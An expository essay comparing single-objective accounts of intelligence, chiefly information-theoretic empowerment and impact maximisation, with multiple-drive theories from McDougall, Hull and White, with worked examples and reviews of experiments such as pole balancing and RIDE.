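# Can one objective explain intelligence? Empowerment, impact maximisation and the case for multiple drives

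## What it would mean for one objective to explain intelligence

Psychologists, biologists and AI researchers have long disagreed about how many basic motives an intelligent system needs. Some argue that intelligent behaviour, in both animals and machines, comes from increasing a single quantity, called the objective. Candidates include an agent's influence over its surroundings, the range of futures it keeps open and the total reward it collects. Others argue that intelligence depends on several innate drives, such as hunger, fear and the need for company, and on inborn tendencies to notice and learn some things more easily than others. In their view, no single quantity can replace these drives and tendencies.

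A rat leaves its nest at dusk, follows a wall, finds spilled grain and eats. It freezes at a noise and bolts home. Some minutes later it comes out again and pushes at a tin lid with no food under it. On one description, the rat was maintaining a single quantity all evening, such as its control over what happens to it. Eating keeps it fit to act, hiding keeps it alive, and the lid might turn out to be useful. On another description, the rat went to the grain because it was hungry, fled because it was afraid, and pushed at the lid out of curiosity once its hunger and fear had died down. Both descriptions fit what the rat did, so its behaviour that evening isn't enough to tell us which is right.

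An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as a rat, a robot or a game-playing program. Its policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, for instance "at this junction, go left seven times in ten". In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent tries to maximise the long-run sum. A designer can give reward for success at a set task, such as reaching the grain, or compute it from the agent's own relation to its surroundings, such as how new they are to it, how far it controls them or how much they surprise it. The second kind is called intrinsic reward.

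A drive is an innate source of motivation tied to a particular need or kind of outcome. Young and Brown's examples of bodily drives in *Drives* include thirst, air hunger, appetites for specific foods and the urge to be active when rested. A bias is an innate tendency to attend to, learn or do some things more readily than others. In his 1908 textbook *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, the British psychologist William McDougall described a young squirrel that had grown up alone in captivity. When first given nuts, it ate some and buried others with all the movements typical of its species.

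### Five claims under one phrase

The claim that one objective explains intelligence can mean any of five things, and evidence for one may give no support to another.

- The objective measures intelligence. The more of the quantity a system can secure across many environments, the more intelligent it is. What bears on this is agreement with other signs of competence: whether high scorers also solve unfamiliar problems, and whether some plainly dull system scores high too. It doesn't matter what the system is after. A student can do well on an intelligence test without caring about the score.
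- Natural selection favoured the objective. Rats that secured more of the quantity left more descendants. The relevant evidence is counts of offspring, the heritability of the trait and comparisons between related species in different habitats.
- The animal wants it. Something inside the rat tracks the quantity and moves the rat towards more of it. Experimenters can test this by setting up conflicts, offering more of the quantity at a cost in food or safety, and by looking for a brain signal that rises and falls with it.
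- The animal behaves as if it maximised the quantity. Here the modeller claims only to predict what the rat does, and the rat need not represent or compute anything of the kind. The evidence is successful prediction in situations that played no part in building the model.
- An engineer can build it in. A machine with this objective and no other will come to behave intelligently. The way to find out is to build one and watch. Success would show that one objective is enough for that machine in that environment, and rats might still work quite differently.

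The easiest mistake is to assume that an animal wants whatever selection favoured. Biologists guard against it by separating ultimate explanations, which concern why selection favoured a trait, from proximate explanations, which concern the mechanism that produces the behaviour now. McDougall's example of the mason-wasp illustrates the difference. The wasp lays its eggs in a mud nest, stocks the nest with caterpillars it has paralysed by stinging, and seals it up. The caterpillars feed young that the wasp will never see, and McDougall wrote that it can have no knowledge of their needs. The ultimate explanation for this behaviour is that it benefits the offspring, but a proximate explanation need not mention them.

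Given that distinction, both descriptions of the rat can be true. In *Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence*, van Gerven (2017) offers something close to each. He first describes behaviour in terms of maximising. An animal cannot directly sense or control how its current actions affect its long-term survival, he reasons, so it has to rely on things within its reach. One way is to evolve sensors and effectors (such as limbs) that give it as much control as its resources allow. Another is to evolve a repertoire of behaviour that extracts as much information as possible from the environment and turns it into good actions. But he then says that in practice behaviour comes from continual competition between drives and incentives, each with dedicated neural circuits. The rewards he lists behind them include a steady body temperature, offspring, the pleasure of play and exploration,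 and things whose value people learn, such as money and praise.

Selection may, without contradiction, have favoured control while producing an animal that feels hunger, fear and curiosity but nothing we would call a wish for control. Van Gerven's article is a review and contains no experiment that would decide whether this is true. A fair amount of the disagreement disappears once people say which level they mean. They would still disagree about the animal's own motives and about whether a single objective would be enough for a machine.

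### When the question is empty

Suppose the rat lies down beside the grain and starves. A determined theorist can still say that it maximised something, namely lying down. The same move works for any behaviour whatever. Write π(s) for the action that a policy picks in situation s, and define the reward for taking action a there as

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

For any policy π, there is a reward function under which an agent that follows π collects the largest possible total. A reward of zero everywhere is even less informative, because every policy maximises it. So the claim that an animal maximises something, without saying what, cannot be false and does not help us predict what the animal will do next.

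Drives can be misused in the same way. McDougall complained that writers used the word "instinct" as "a cloak for ignorance" about actions they had not tried to understand. One of his examples was a medical writer's promise that a drunkard who lives on fruit will "become instinctively a teetotaler". McDougall's book did not end the confusion. In 1924 the sociologist Luther Bernard still wrote, in *Instinct*, that hardly any concept in the social sciences had such an uncertain meaning.

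In *The Whimsical Condition of Social Psychology, and of Mankind* (1935), the American psychologist Edwin Holt criticised social psychologists for presenting the name of a phenomenon as its cause, as when wolves are said to go about in herds because of a "herd instinct". Holt believed that self-interest shows in every transaction between people, which makes him something of a single-objective theorist, but he still refused to treat it as an explanation. He argued that the word "self-interest" no more makes people selfish than the word "gravitation" makes bodies gravitate. His remedy was to study the living body, from the embryo's first random movements onwards, to find the process that produces the behaviour.

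That remedy suits claims about mechanism but doesn't help with as-if claims, which are not meant to describe mechanism and need a different safeguard. Both kinds of single-objective account must be specified in advance and must rule out something an animal could plausibly do. Besides naming a quantity, the theorist has to fix the horizon (how many steps ahead the agent looks) and what the agent can sense, because adjusting either afterwards can rescue almost any failed prediction.

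How well an objective passes this test depends on how much behaviour it rules out. One that rules out only starving next to food barely passes. Multiple-drive accounts have to meet the same standard, because a theorist who can add a drive or change the relative strength of existing ones after each surprising result has also ruled nothing out.

### An objective in bits

Some of the single-objective proposals do well on the first half of the test because they define the quantity mathematically before anyone observes an animal's behaviour. Several draw on information theory, and an example with one button can introduce the two ideas they need.

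Put the rat in a box with a button and a lamp. At each step it either presses the button or leaves it alone; call this X. The lamp is then either lit or dark; call this Y. The mutual information between X and Y is the number of bits that knowing one tells you, on average, about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the lamp for someone who has not seen what the rat did, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty in bits is

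h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which comes to exactly 1 bit for a fair coin.

If the rat presses the button half the time, and the lamp lights on every press and stays dark otherwise, then H(Y) is 1 bit, H(Y|X) is zero, and the action carries 1 bit about the lamp. If a loose wire flips the result 10% of the time, the lamp is still lit half the time, so H(Y) is still 1 bit. But knowing whether the rat pressed now leaves h(0.1), or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty about the lamp. The mutual information falls to about 0.53 bits, so a fault in one trial out of ten destroys nearly half the information. The mutual information is zero if the wire flips the result half the time, but returns to 1 bit if it flips the result every time, because a lamp that always does the opposite is perfectly controllable.

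Mutual information depends on the rat's habits as well as on the wiring. A rat that presses the perfect button nine times in ten gets only 0.47 bits, and a rat that never presses gets none. Channel capacity removes the habits. It is the largest mutual information that any mix of actions can achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

In this box an even mix is best, so the capacity is 1 bit with the perfect button and about 0.53 bits with the faulty one. A rat asleep beside the perfect button has a capacity of 1 bit, even though its actual behaviour carries no information about the lamp. Capacity therefore measures what an agent could bring about, whether or not it does so. Empowerment, the best known of the influence-based objectives, is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it can later sense.

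The second half of the test is to say what such an objective rules out. Suppose a theorist claims that rats prefer places where this capacity is high, measured one step ahead and counting only the lamp. The claim predicts that a rat offered two boxes with equal food and shelter will settle in the one with the working button. A rat that has no preference, or prefers the box with the loose wire, counts against the claim. The theorist may answer that the faulty lamp was more surprising and that rats like surprise. That could well be right, but seeking surprise is a different objective and needs its own test.

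### From lists of instincts to a need for competence

Psychologists argued over the number of motives long before anyone expressed an objective in bits. McDougall firmly believed there were many. He defined an instinct as an inherited disposition to notice objects of a certain class, to feel a particular excitement on noticing them, and to act towards them in a particular way, or at least feel the impulse to. He named seven principal instincts, each with its own emotion: flight, repulsion, curiosity, pugnacity, self-abasement, self-assertion and the parental instinct. He also listed reproduction, herding, acquisition and construction, whose emotions were less definite. In a retrospective with the same title as McDougall's book, *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, Richards (2008) counts 11 instincts in the book's first edition and 16 by 1936, with laughter, morality and religion among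 the additions.

A list of instincts that grows like this can be criticised for explaining nothing, and McDougall had tried to answer that criticism in advance. Before adding an instinct, he asked whether the higher animals clearly show the same impulse, and whether it sometimes appears in people in a morbidly exaggerated form, independently of the others. These tests do limit the list, though it is hard to see how a religious instinct could pass the one about animals.

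Some of his claims about how instincts interact come close to predictions. He thought that curiosity and fear both respond to the unfamiliar, and that a little strangeness attracts an animal while a lot drives it away. A horse will therefore approach an old coat on the ground, shy away and approach again. But he offered no way to measure strangeness beforehand, so any approach can be explained afterwards as a response to mild strangeness.

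The American psychologist Robert Woodworth took the word "drive" from machinery, where it meant the supply of energy that sets a machine in motion. According to *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019), Clark Hull proposed a stricter theory in 1943, in which all drives stem from four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. In this theory, an unmet need produces arousal, and animals learn whatever behaviour reduces it. Other things, such as money, can become rewarding if they regularly accompany the reduction of a drive, but they stop being rewarding unless the pairing recurs from time to time.

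Hull is hard to place in the dispute because he proposed four needs but one rule for all of them, which was to reduce arousal. His theory does very well on the test because, under his rule, an animal would never go out of its way to raise its own arousal when doing so would serve none of those needs.

Henry Nissen reported in 1930 that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach a part of a maze that was new to them. Ryan and colleagues point out that Hull's framework had no clear explanation for this, since crossing the grid increases arousal. By the 1950s, some psychologists had proposed repairing the framework by adding drives to explore and to manipulate. But if the only evidence for a drive to explore is that animals explore, the drive doesn't explain the behaviour, and Holt's complaint about the herd instinct applies here too.

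In *Motivation reconsidered* (1959), Robert White argued that animals and people have a separate motive to deal effectively with their environment, which hunger and the other bodily drives do not account for. Woodworth had anticipated him in 1918 with remarks on the pleasure of being a cause. In White's account, a young animal plays for the feeling of efficacy, but the biological purpose of play is competence, the knowledge and skill that may determine whether the animal survives hunger, thirst or danger. His theory implies that an animal should care whether its actions have effects, which makes the motive more than a new name for exploration. For example, a toy that moves when pushed should hold the animal's interest longer than one that moves by itself.

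White added this motive to the bodily drives without replacing them. Later work in the same line by Deci and Ryan (2000) likewise treats competence as one of three psychological needs, alongside autonomy and relatedness to other people. Anyone who claims that influence over the environment is the single objective has to go much further than White and show that the rat's hunger and its fear of the noise come from the pursuit of control, even though they seem to compete with it.

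## Empowerment, the capacity to influence what one later senses

White's account kept hunger as a drive and added competence. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, looked for something that might underlie both. In 2005 they introduced empowerment, which they hoped would measure the value of sugar to a bacterium, rank to a chimpanzee and money to a person on one scale.

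*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) starts from the observation that natural selection gives an animal little guidance. A single wrong action can kill the animal, and in its lifetime it can try only a tiny fraction of the behaviours open to it. Selection gives it some biases, but works slowly and on populations that are small compared with the number of possible behaviours. An animal would therefore benefit from an immediate sign of how good its current situation is. This sign should be universal, so that one definition applies to every species and body, and local, so that it depends only on what the animal could do in the next few steps.

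The 2008 paper suggests that sugar, rank and money are all useful because they give an agent more options. More sugar gives a bacterium more time to move somewhere better, higher rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and more money lets a person do more things. Players of the board game Othello already use a crude version of this measure called mobility, the number of moves available. Empowerment extends mobility to worlds where actions sometimes fail and where the agent sees only part of what it has done. It measures, in the paper's words, "how much an agent can do and perceive to be doing". It depends only on how the agent's actions change the world and how the world changes its sensors, so it requires no task or outside reward.

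The theory could also explain how motives such as hunger and fear evolved. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that evolution might first favour animals that keep their options open, and that this general tendency then develops into specialised drives such as hunger, pain avoidance and temperature regulation.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, use a corkscrew to make a similar case. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they don't need to work out how it would affect their survival to prefer this. On this view, having options is a proxy for being prepared, and being prepared is a proxy for future reproductive success, though both links are hypotheses.

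### The formula

For an agent in a world whose present state is r, looking n steps ahead, empowerment is

Eₙ(r) = max over p(a) of I(A; S | r)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, which the formula treats as a single action, and S is what the agent's sensors read after the last one. I is the mutual information from the lamp-and-button example, measured in bits, and p(a) is a probability distribution over action sequences. Because empowerment is a channel capacity, it doesn't depend on how the agent usually acts. It measures how much influence the agent could have, whether or not the agent uses it. The distribution that achieves the maximum is used only to measure the state's empowerment, and an agent that seeks empowerment need not choose its actions from it.

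The information has to reach the sensors through the actions. Suppose a rat always runs for cover shortly before rain. The mutual information between the running and the rain would be high, though the rat has no influence on the weather. Klyubin and colleagues exclude such correlations by imagining the body's controller replaced with a source of pure randomness. Any trace of that randomness in later sensor readings must have come through the actions.

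The mutual information can be written as H(S) − H(S|A), which splits it into two requirements. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization*, describes these as the variety of achievable outcomes and their controllability. Television static scores zero because the viewer can't control it, despite its variety. A jammed door also scores zero because its state never varies, even though it is perfectly predictable.

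The formula assigns each state an empowerment value but doesn't specify which action to take. A common solution is a greedy rule in which the agent calculates the empowerment of the state each available action would lead to, then takes the action that leads to the highest value.

### Two steps on a grid

In a world without chance, each action sequence leads to exactly one reading, so H(S|A) is zero. H(S) is largest when all reachable readings are equally likely, so empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can reach.

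An agent in a large room of square cells can move north, south, east or west or stay put. It senses only which cell it is in, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. With two steps it has 25 possible sequences. Away from the walls, these lead to only 13 different cells, because many sequences end in the same place. Five of them, for example, return the agent to its starting cell. Its empowerment is therefore log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. An agent that picked among the 25 sequences at random would convey only 3.54 bits, because it would return to its starting cell too often. The formula avoids this loss by taking the maximum over all ways of choosing the sequences.

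From a corner, the same 25 sequences reach only 6 cells, or 2.58 bits. From one step along the wall, the agent could reach 8 cells, so the greedy rule moves it there. Its next move, away from the wall, raises the count to 11, and two more moves raise it to 12 and then 13. The agent therefore reaches the open in four moves without any specific instruction to avoid corners.

In this example, empowerment doesn't predict what the agent will do once it reaches the middle of the room, because every cell there scores 3.70 bits. The agent has no reason to prefer one cell to another, or to do anything at all, whereas a rat at that point might look for food.

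Noise lowers empowerment. Suppose that in one trial out of five, a gust of wind catches the agent after its two moves and drops it at random in one of the 13 cells. The agent can still reach the same number of cells, but it can no longer rely on arriving where it intended, and its empowerment falls from 3.70 to 2.35 bits. A sheltered corner offers 2.58 bits, so an empowerment maximiser choosing between the two should now prefer the corner, even though it can reach fewer cells from there.

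A dead agent has zero empowerment, because every action sequence leads to the same sensor reading and log₂ 1 is zero. Salge and colleagues treat vanishing empowerment as equivalent to death, and they point out that maximising empowerment gives an agent a built-in reason to stay alive. But that reason is narrow. A pit next to the agent counts as one more reachable outcome, like any other cell, and the agent stays out because its empowerment would be zero at the bottom. An anaesthetised rat also has zero empowerment if it will not wake within n steps, and a slow poison does not change the value until its effects fall within the horizon.

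### Computing it, and where that breaks down

When actions have uncertain results, calculating empowerment requires finding the best mix of action sequences, because counting outcomes no longer works. The standard method is the 1972 Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which finds the capacity of any channel with a finite number of inputs and outputs.

1. Give every action sequence a the same probability.
2. For each sequence compute d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / q(s)], summing over all sensor readings s, where q(s) is the overall probability of s under the current mix. This number is large when a sequence leads to readings that the others seldom produce.
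3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
4. Repeat until the average of d(a) under the mix stops changing. That average is the empowerment.

The number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With five possible moves, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps, nearly 10 million of ten and about 95 trillion of twenty. The algorithm also needs p(s|a) for every sequence, which usually requires a model of the world that lets the agent return to the same state and try again. Klyubin and colleagues concede that this makes empowerment harder to compute than rival measures, many of which an agent can estimate as it acts.

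A noiseless sensor that could read a continuous quantity, such as position, to infinitely many decimal places would have infinite capacity, so the modeller has to assume some noise or sort the readings into bins. Binning can make an agent appear to have influence that it doesn't have. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and a modeller who rounds its position to the nearest whole number. The agent seems to have more influence at 1.5 than at 1.0, but only because the rounding changes at 1.5.

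Researchers work around these limits by approximating. One method keeps only the action sequences that contribute most, extends each by a few more steps, and prunes again. Another treats the effect of actions as roughly linear, with bell-shaped noise, which reduces the problem to one that communications engineers have already solved. Later work trains neural networks, which made empowerment practical to estimate for larger artificial agents.

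### Three hypotheses, none of them established

Salge and colleagues sort the claims for empowerment into three hypotheses, which match three of the meanings that "one objective explains intelligence" can have.

The behavioural hypothesis is that natural selection has produced organisms that, in the absence of specific goals, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. A stronger version is that animals actually compute their empowerment. Salge and colleagues mention this version only for completeness and do not propose it for biology, and Klyubin and colleagues think it unlikely that organisms measure and optimise empowerment directly.

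The evolutionary hypothesis is that adaptation of an organism's body tends to increase its empowerment. Sensors that register nothing the animal can affect, and limbs whose effects it cannot sense, use energy and should degenerate over generations. Salge and colleagues mention fish that live in permanent darkness and have no need for highly developed eyes. These fish fit the hypothesis, but they fit equally well with the simpler idea that useless organs waste energy.

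The AI hypothesis is an engineering claim that empowerment gives a machine behaviour useful for a wide range of later goals. Its proponents acknowledge that an agent that maximises empowerment will not go to a state with few options, even when that state is the goal.

They also write that the work so far, including their own, does not conclusively support any of the three hypotheses, and that the hypotheses may be too general to test experimentally until someone applies them to a particular animal or task. They describe a good test of the evolutionary hypothesis, which is to evolve simulated creatures for some other objective and see whether the creatures' empowerment rises anyway.

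In a different kind of experiment, Klyubin and colleagues had placed an agent on an infinite grid with a signal source at its centre and let a simulated evolution choose where to put up to 20 detectors. Fitness was the agent's four-step empowerment, minus a small penalty per detector. For agents that started up to 11 cells from the source, the best detectors formed a blob that more or less recorded position relative to the source. From 12 cells outwards, they formed an arc that recorded only the source's direction, a switch that nobody had designed. Because empowerment was the fitness measure, the experiment can show what selection for empowerment would produce, but not whether natural selection favours empowerment. When the researchers evolved actions for a fixed sensor instead, many different sets did equally well, so the theory predicts much less about limbs than about senses, at least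 when movement carries no penalty.

### A pole and some blocks

The clearest early demonstration uses a pole hinged to the top of a wheeled cart. This is a standard exercise in control engineering, normally with the goal of keeping the pole upright, but Klyubin and colleagues set no goal. Their agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. They computed its empowerment over all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes, with the pole's final angle, sorted into 101 bins, as the only sensor reading.

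If the pole starts at rest and leans beyond a critical angle, it falls whatever the agent does, and empowerment drops to zero. Among poles at rest, the upright one has the highest empowerment. Some leaning poles that are already swinging back towards the vertical have slightly more, by 0.07 bits, but the agent cannot reach those states with its own pushes. A greedy controller balanced the pole by choosing, at each step, the push with the higher expected empowerment.

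Klyubin and colleagues consider the case where somebody might want the pole to fall to the right. They answer that an agent holding the pole upright can let it fall to the right whenever that becomes the goal, while an agent whose pole has already fallen cannot put it back up. A highly empowered state is therefore a good one to be in while the goal is still unknown. That seems right for the pole, but it assumes that a goal will eventually arrive, and empowerment doesn't supply one.

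Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, put an agent in a three-dimensional world of blocks, inspired by Minecraft, that it could rebuild. An earlier description of the project, *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), lists what the agent can do with blocks: pick up an adjacent one, place it in an empty space, destroy the one it is carrying, or do nothing. The 2014 version used a sample of the possible action sequences to keep the computation manageable.

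Agents with different bodies left recognisably different worlds behind. The researchers compare this to an explorer who finds the ruins of Machu Picchu and knows at once that people built them, because the stairs and doors fit human bodies. An agent that faced hazards first secured its survival and then made more of the world accessible. Random sampling also led agents to different solutions of the same problem. The researchers call their results simple and exploratory. Still, the block experiments show that an agent can build useful things without any reward for building, which goes beyond what balancing a pole required. They don't establish whether beavers, another of the researchers' examples, build for a similar reason.

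### The choice of sensors and horizon

The modeller has to choose the actions, the sensors and the horizon, but empowerment then needs no further adjustment. The pole agent, for example, sensed only the pole's angle. If it had sensed only the cart's position, the angle would presumably have mattered much less.

Salge and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which an agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle. When the agent can push the box and see it, five-step empowerment rises near the box, because two paths that end in the same cell may leave the box in different places. When the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is the same across the grid, as if there were no box. When the box cannot be moved, empowerment falls near it whether or not the agent sees it, because the box is in the way. The box can therefore attract the agent, repel it or leave it indifferent,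 depending on whether the agent can move it and see it.

Memory can make up for some missing sensors. Klyubin and colleagues had a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, tilt its head at random while an infra-red sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. They sometimes placed a book there. They then searched for a two-state memory that would raise the robot's empowerment, using only the robot's actions and sensor readings. Where knowing about the book made a significant difference to empowerment, the search tended to find a memory that gave the robot nearly as much empowerment as being told whether the book was there.

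The horizon matters at least as much. With one step, an agent in a tiny room may score as high as one in an open field if no wall is right beside it. With 100 steps in a maze of 100 cells, the agent can reach any cell from any other, so every cell scores 6.64 bits and the agent has no reason to go anywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because with unlimited power and knowledge, no state is better than another. Between these extremes, even a short horizon can reveal something about the whole environment. In the 2005 maze, cells with high five-step empowerment tended to have a short average distance to all the others. But this connection can fail when something important lies just beyond the horizon, and nobody has worked out in general when it holds.

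Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the main free variable of their model, and they use it to answer the objection that a predator loses empowerment in the short run when it uses energy and time to chase prey. Over a longer horizon, the chase increases empowerment because a fed predator lives to act again. That may be true, but the theory gives no way to fix the horizon beforehand, so a theorist can watch the predator first, then choose a long horizon to explain a chase or a short one to explain a nap.

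Even with both choices fixed, the formula counts every distinguishable difference equally. Ten lamps, each with its own button, give 10 bits of empowerment, while a lever that delivers either food or water gives 1 bit, at least until the horizon is long enough to include hunger or thirst. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a general version of this for a machine that tries to empower a person. They construct cases in which the most empowering controls give the person vast influence over things that serve none of their possible goals, while less empowering controls would have let the person's actions reveal exactly which goal they were pursuing. In simulations of random one-step environments, empowerment was correlated with a measure of how well a person could attain their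 goals, but the two were far from interchangeable.

### What the proposal leaves to drives

The founding papers claim less than a single-objective theory needs. Klyubin and colleagues seek a principle to guide behaviour "in absence of overwhelming imprinted drives", which might also modulate an animal's existing drives. A starving rat that ignores every option except food is therefore no counterexample. But until somebody specifies in advance when a drive counts as overwhelming, this exemption also means that many tests cannot count against the theory.

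They suggest that drives began as a general tendency to keep options open, which would restore the larger claim as a claim about evolutionary history. They call this path hypothetical and offer no fossil, genetic or comparative evidence for it.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, go further towards the multiple-drive view. Survival, they write, forces organisms into activities that maximising empowerment cannot express and that require explicit goals. Their proposal keeps the maximum in the original formula but admits only those mixes of action sequences that promise at least a set amount of reward:

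max over p(a) of I(A; S | r), subject to E[Q(r, A)] ≥ Q̄

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts with a given action sequence, and Q̄ is the minimum it will accept. Raising Q̄ commits the agent more firmly to its goal and can reduce its empowerment. An agent with a lower Q̄ gives up some reward but keeps more options open, which helps if the goal changes without warning. Empowerment is clearly useful in this scheme, but the goal comes from the reward.

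### Feedback, whole paths and plasticity

In the original formula, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance, without seeing the result of any of them. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a rat's button works normally or in reverse, and the rat doesn't know which. Over two steps, its choice of actions alone carries no information about the lamp's final state, so its empowerment is zero. But a rat that watches the lamp after the first step can work out which way the button works and set the lamp as it likes on the second.

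Philippe Capdepuy proposed a closed-loop version that allows for this. It replaces mutual information with directed information, which adds up, step by step, what the actions so far convey about the latest observation beyond what earlier observations already gave away:

I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

For the rat with the unknown wiring, it is 1 bit. In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected that feedback would make little difference in most settings while requiring much more computation.

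Stas Tiomkin, Salge and Polani continued this work in 2025 under the name process empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who cite them as the inspiration for their own definition, allow feedback and count the agent's entire path instead of only where it ends up. On the grid, two steps in the open give 25 distinguishable paths, or 4.64 bits, and two steps from a corner give 11, or 3.46 bits, so the agent still leaves the corner.

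*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) reverses the direction of the measure. It defines plasticity as the directed information from an agent's observations to its actions, or how far what it observes can shape what it does. The environment also receives and sends signals, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. In a two-player poker game, each player's power to influence the other is the other's capacity to respond.

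Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period have a joint upper limit, so it cannot maximise both. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light switches at random, so the mouse receives the most new information. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse sees only what it has caused.

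The limit applies to the information that actually passes between a particular agent and its environment, so it doesn't imply that an agent must give up the ability to learn in order to have potential influence. An agent can also alternate between periods of learning and periods of control. But a mouse that only increased the influence it exerted would settle in the room with the working lever, where it could learn nothing new from the light.

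## Impact, the change an agent actually makes

An agent can have a lot of empowerment while doing nothing. Someone who thinks intelligence shows in results may prefer to measure impact, the change an agent's actions actually produce. Maximising impact can lead to very different behaviour from maximising the capacity for it, though the two are easy to confuse because an agent without influence cannot have any impact.

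Suppose an agent has a hammer and a box with three switches, each controlling one lamp. The agent can set all the switches in one step, so it can choose any of 8 lamp patterns, which gives it log₂ 8 = 3 bits of control over the lamps. The box has 40 parts, including the switches and lamps, and impact is the number of parts an action changes. Moving all three switches changes 6 parts, the switches and their lamps. Hitting the box with the hammer changes all 40, but afterwards the lamps stay dark whatever the agent does, so its control over them falls to 0 bits.

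An agent will smash the box if it maximises its impact over one step. If it maximises its control over the lamps instead, it will leave the hammer alone, but it may never touch the switches either, because it has 3 bits of control whatever position the switches are in.

### Bits an agent could send and bits it does send

Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, separated the most information that an agent could send to its later sensor readings, using any controller its body and knowledge allow, from the information it sends with the controller it has. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, call the two quantities potential and effective empowerment:

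E_eff(π, s₀) = I(Z; S₊ | s₀), when the agent follows π

E_pot(s₀) = max over π of E_eff(π, s₀)

Here s₀ is the starting state and π is a set of skills, each of which is a policy that can react to events as it runs. Z is a random label that determines which skill the agent carries out, and S₊ is the agent's state at a randomly chosen later time. Effective empowerment is the number of bits that the choice of skill conveys about that later state. Potential empowerment is the highest value this number can take across all possible sets of skills.

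Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker. She maximises potential empowerment by climbing to the peak, where many trails begin, and staying there. She maximises effective empowerment from the peak by walking down different trails on different days. If she always took the same trail, she would send no information, like the rat that never pressed its button.

Effective empowerment and impact both concern actual behaviour, but they can still differ. The table shows both for the box, with the bits counted over one step.

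| What the agent does | Parts changed | Bits sent | Bits it can send afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box alone | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Picks one of the 8 settings at random | 3 on average | 3 | 3 |
| Always moves all three switches | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Always smashes the box | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Picking settings at random is the best way to send bits but achieves nothing else. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) makes a similar point about on-policy empowerment, his term for a one-step version of effective empowerment. An agent can get plenty of it by staying in a small area with many states to switch between.

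High potential empowerment doesn't guarantee usefulness either. Ji and colleagues prove that in a world with finitely many states, a state's potential empowerment sets a lower limit on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a reward it learns about later. The proof assumes the unknown reward is equally likely to point in any direction. If some directions are more likely than others, or the states form a continuum, an agent can have high empowerment and still adapt very little.

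### A baseline and a measure of change

The hammer's score of 40 depends on two choices. One is the baseline to compare the result with, which here was the state of the box a moment earlier. The other is what counts as change. An observer who counted only the lamps would score the hammer no higher than switching everything off.

Any measure of impact needs both choices, and neither has an obvious default. If the baseline is the world as the agent first found it, the moving hands of a clock count towards the agent's impact. Comparing with the world as it would have been without the agent avoids this, but requires working out what would have happened. Several research groups have built impact into artificial agents, and their methods differ mainly in how they make these two choices.

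### Rewarding changes to the surroundings

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, gave reinforcement learners an intrinsic reward for making changes. RIDE stands for Rewarding Impact-Driven Exploration, and they designed it for tasks where success is so rare that an agent seldom gets any outside reward to learn from. For a move from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁, the reward is

R = ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ / √N(sₜ₊₁)

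φ(s) is the list of numbers with which a neural network represents a state, and the double bars stand for the distance between two such lists. N is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current episode, meaning one attempt at the task. The baseline is therefore the previous moment, and the network determines what counts as change.

The network learns its representation from two side tasks: working out which action led from one state to the next, and predicting the next state's representation from the current one and the action. Nothing in this training encourages it to represent things the agent cannot affect. Raileanu and Rocktäschel kept the agent's reward out of the network's training, because the agent could otherwise have raised its score by pushing representations further apart without changing anything in the world. Dividing by √N discourages the agent from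 going back and forth between two very different states. A second visit earns 71% of the full reward and a fourth earns half.

The RIDE paper tests the method in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds with doors, keys and boxes, where each episode takes place in a newly generated maze. It compares RIDE with a standard learner that had no intrinsic reward and with three methods that reward novelty or surprise. The standard learner made no progress on any of the tasks. Only RIDE succeeded on the hardest ones, where the other methods had earned no reward after more than 100 million frames of training.

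This may be because RIDE rewards some actions much more than others. In one seven-room maze, a trained RIDE agent received an average of 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. An agent rewarded for prediction error received between 0.005 and 0.006 for each. When the researchers removed the outside reward and trained the agents on changing ten-room mazes, RIDE agents explored every room, while none of the others got past the fourth.

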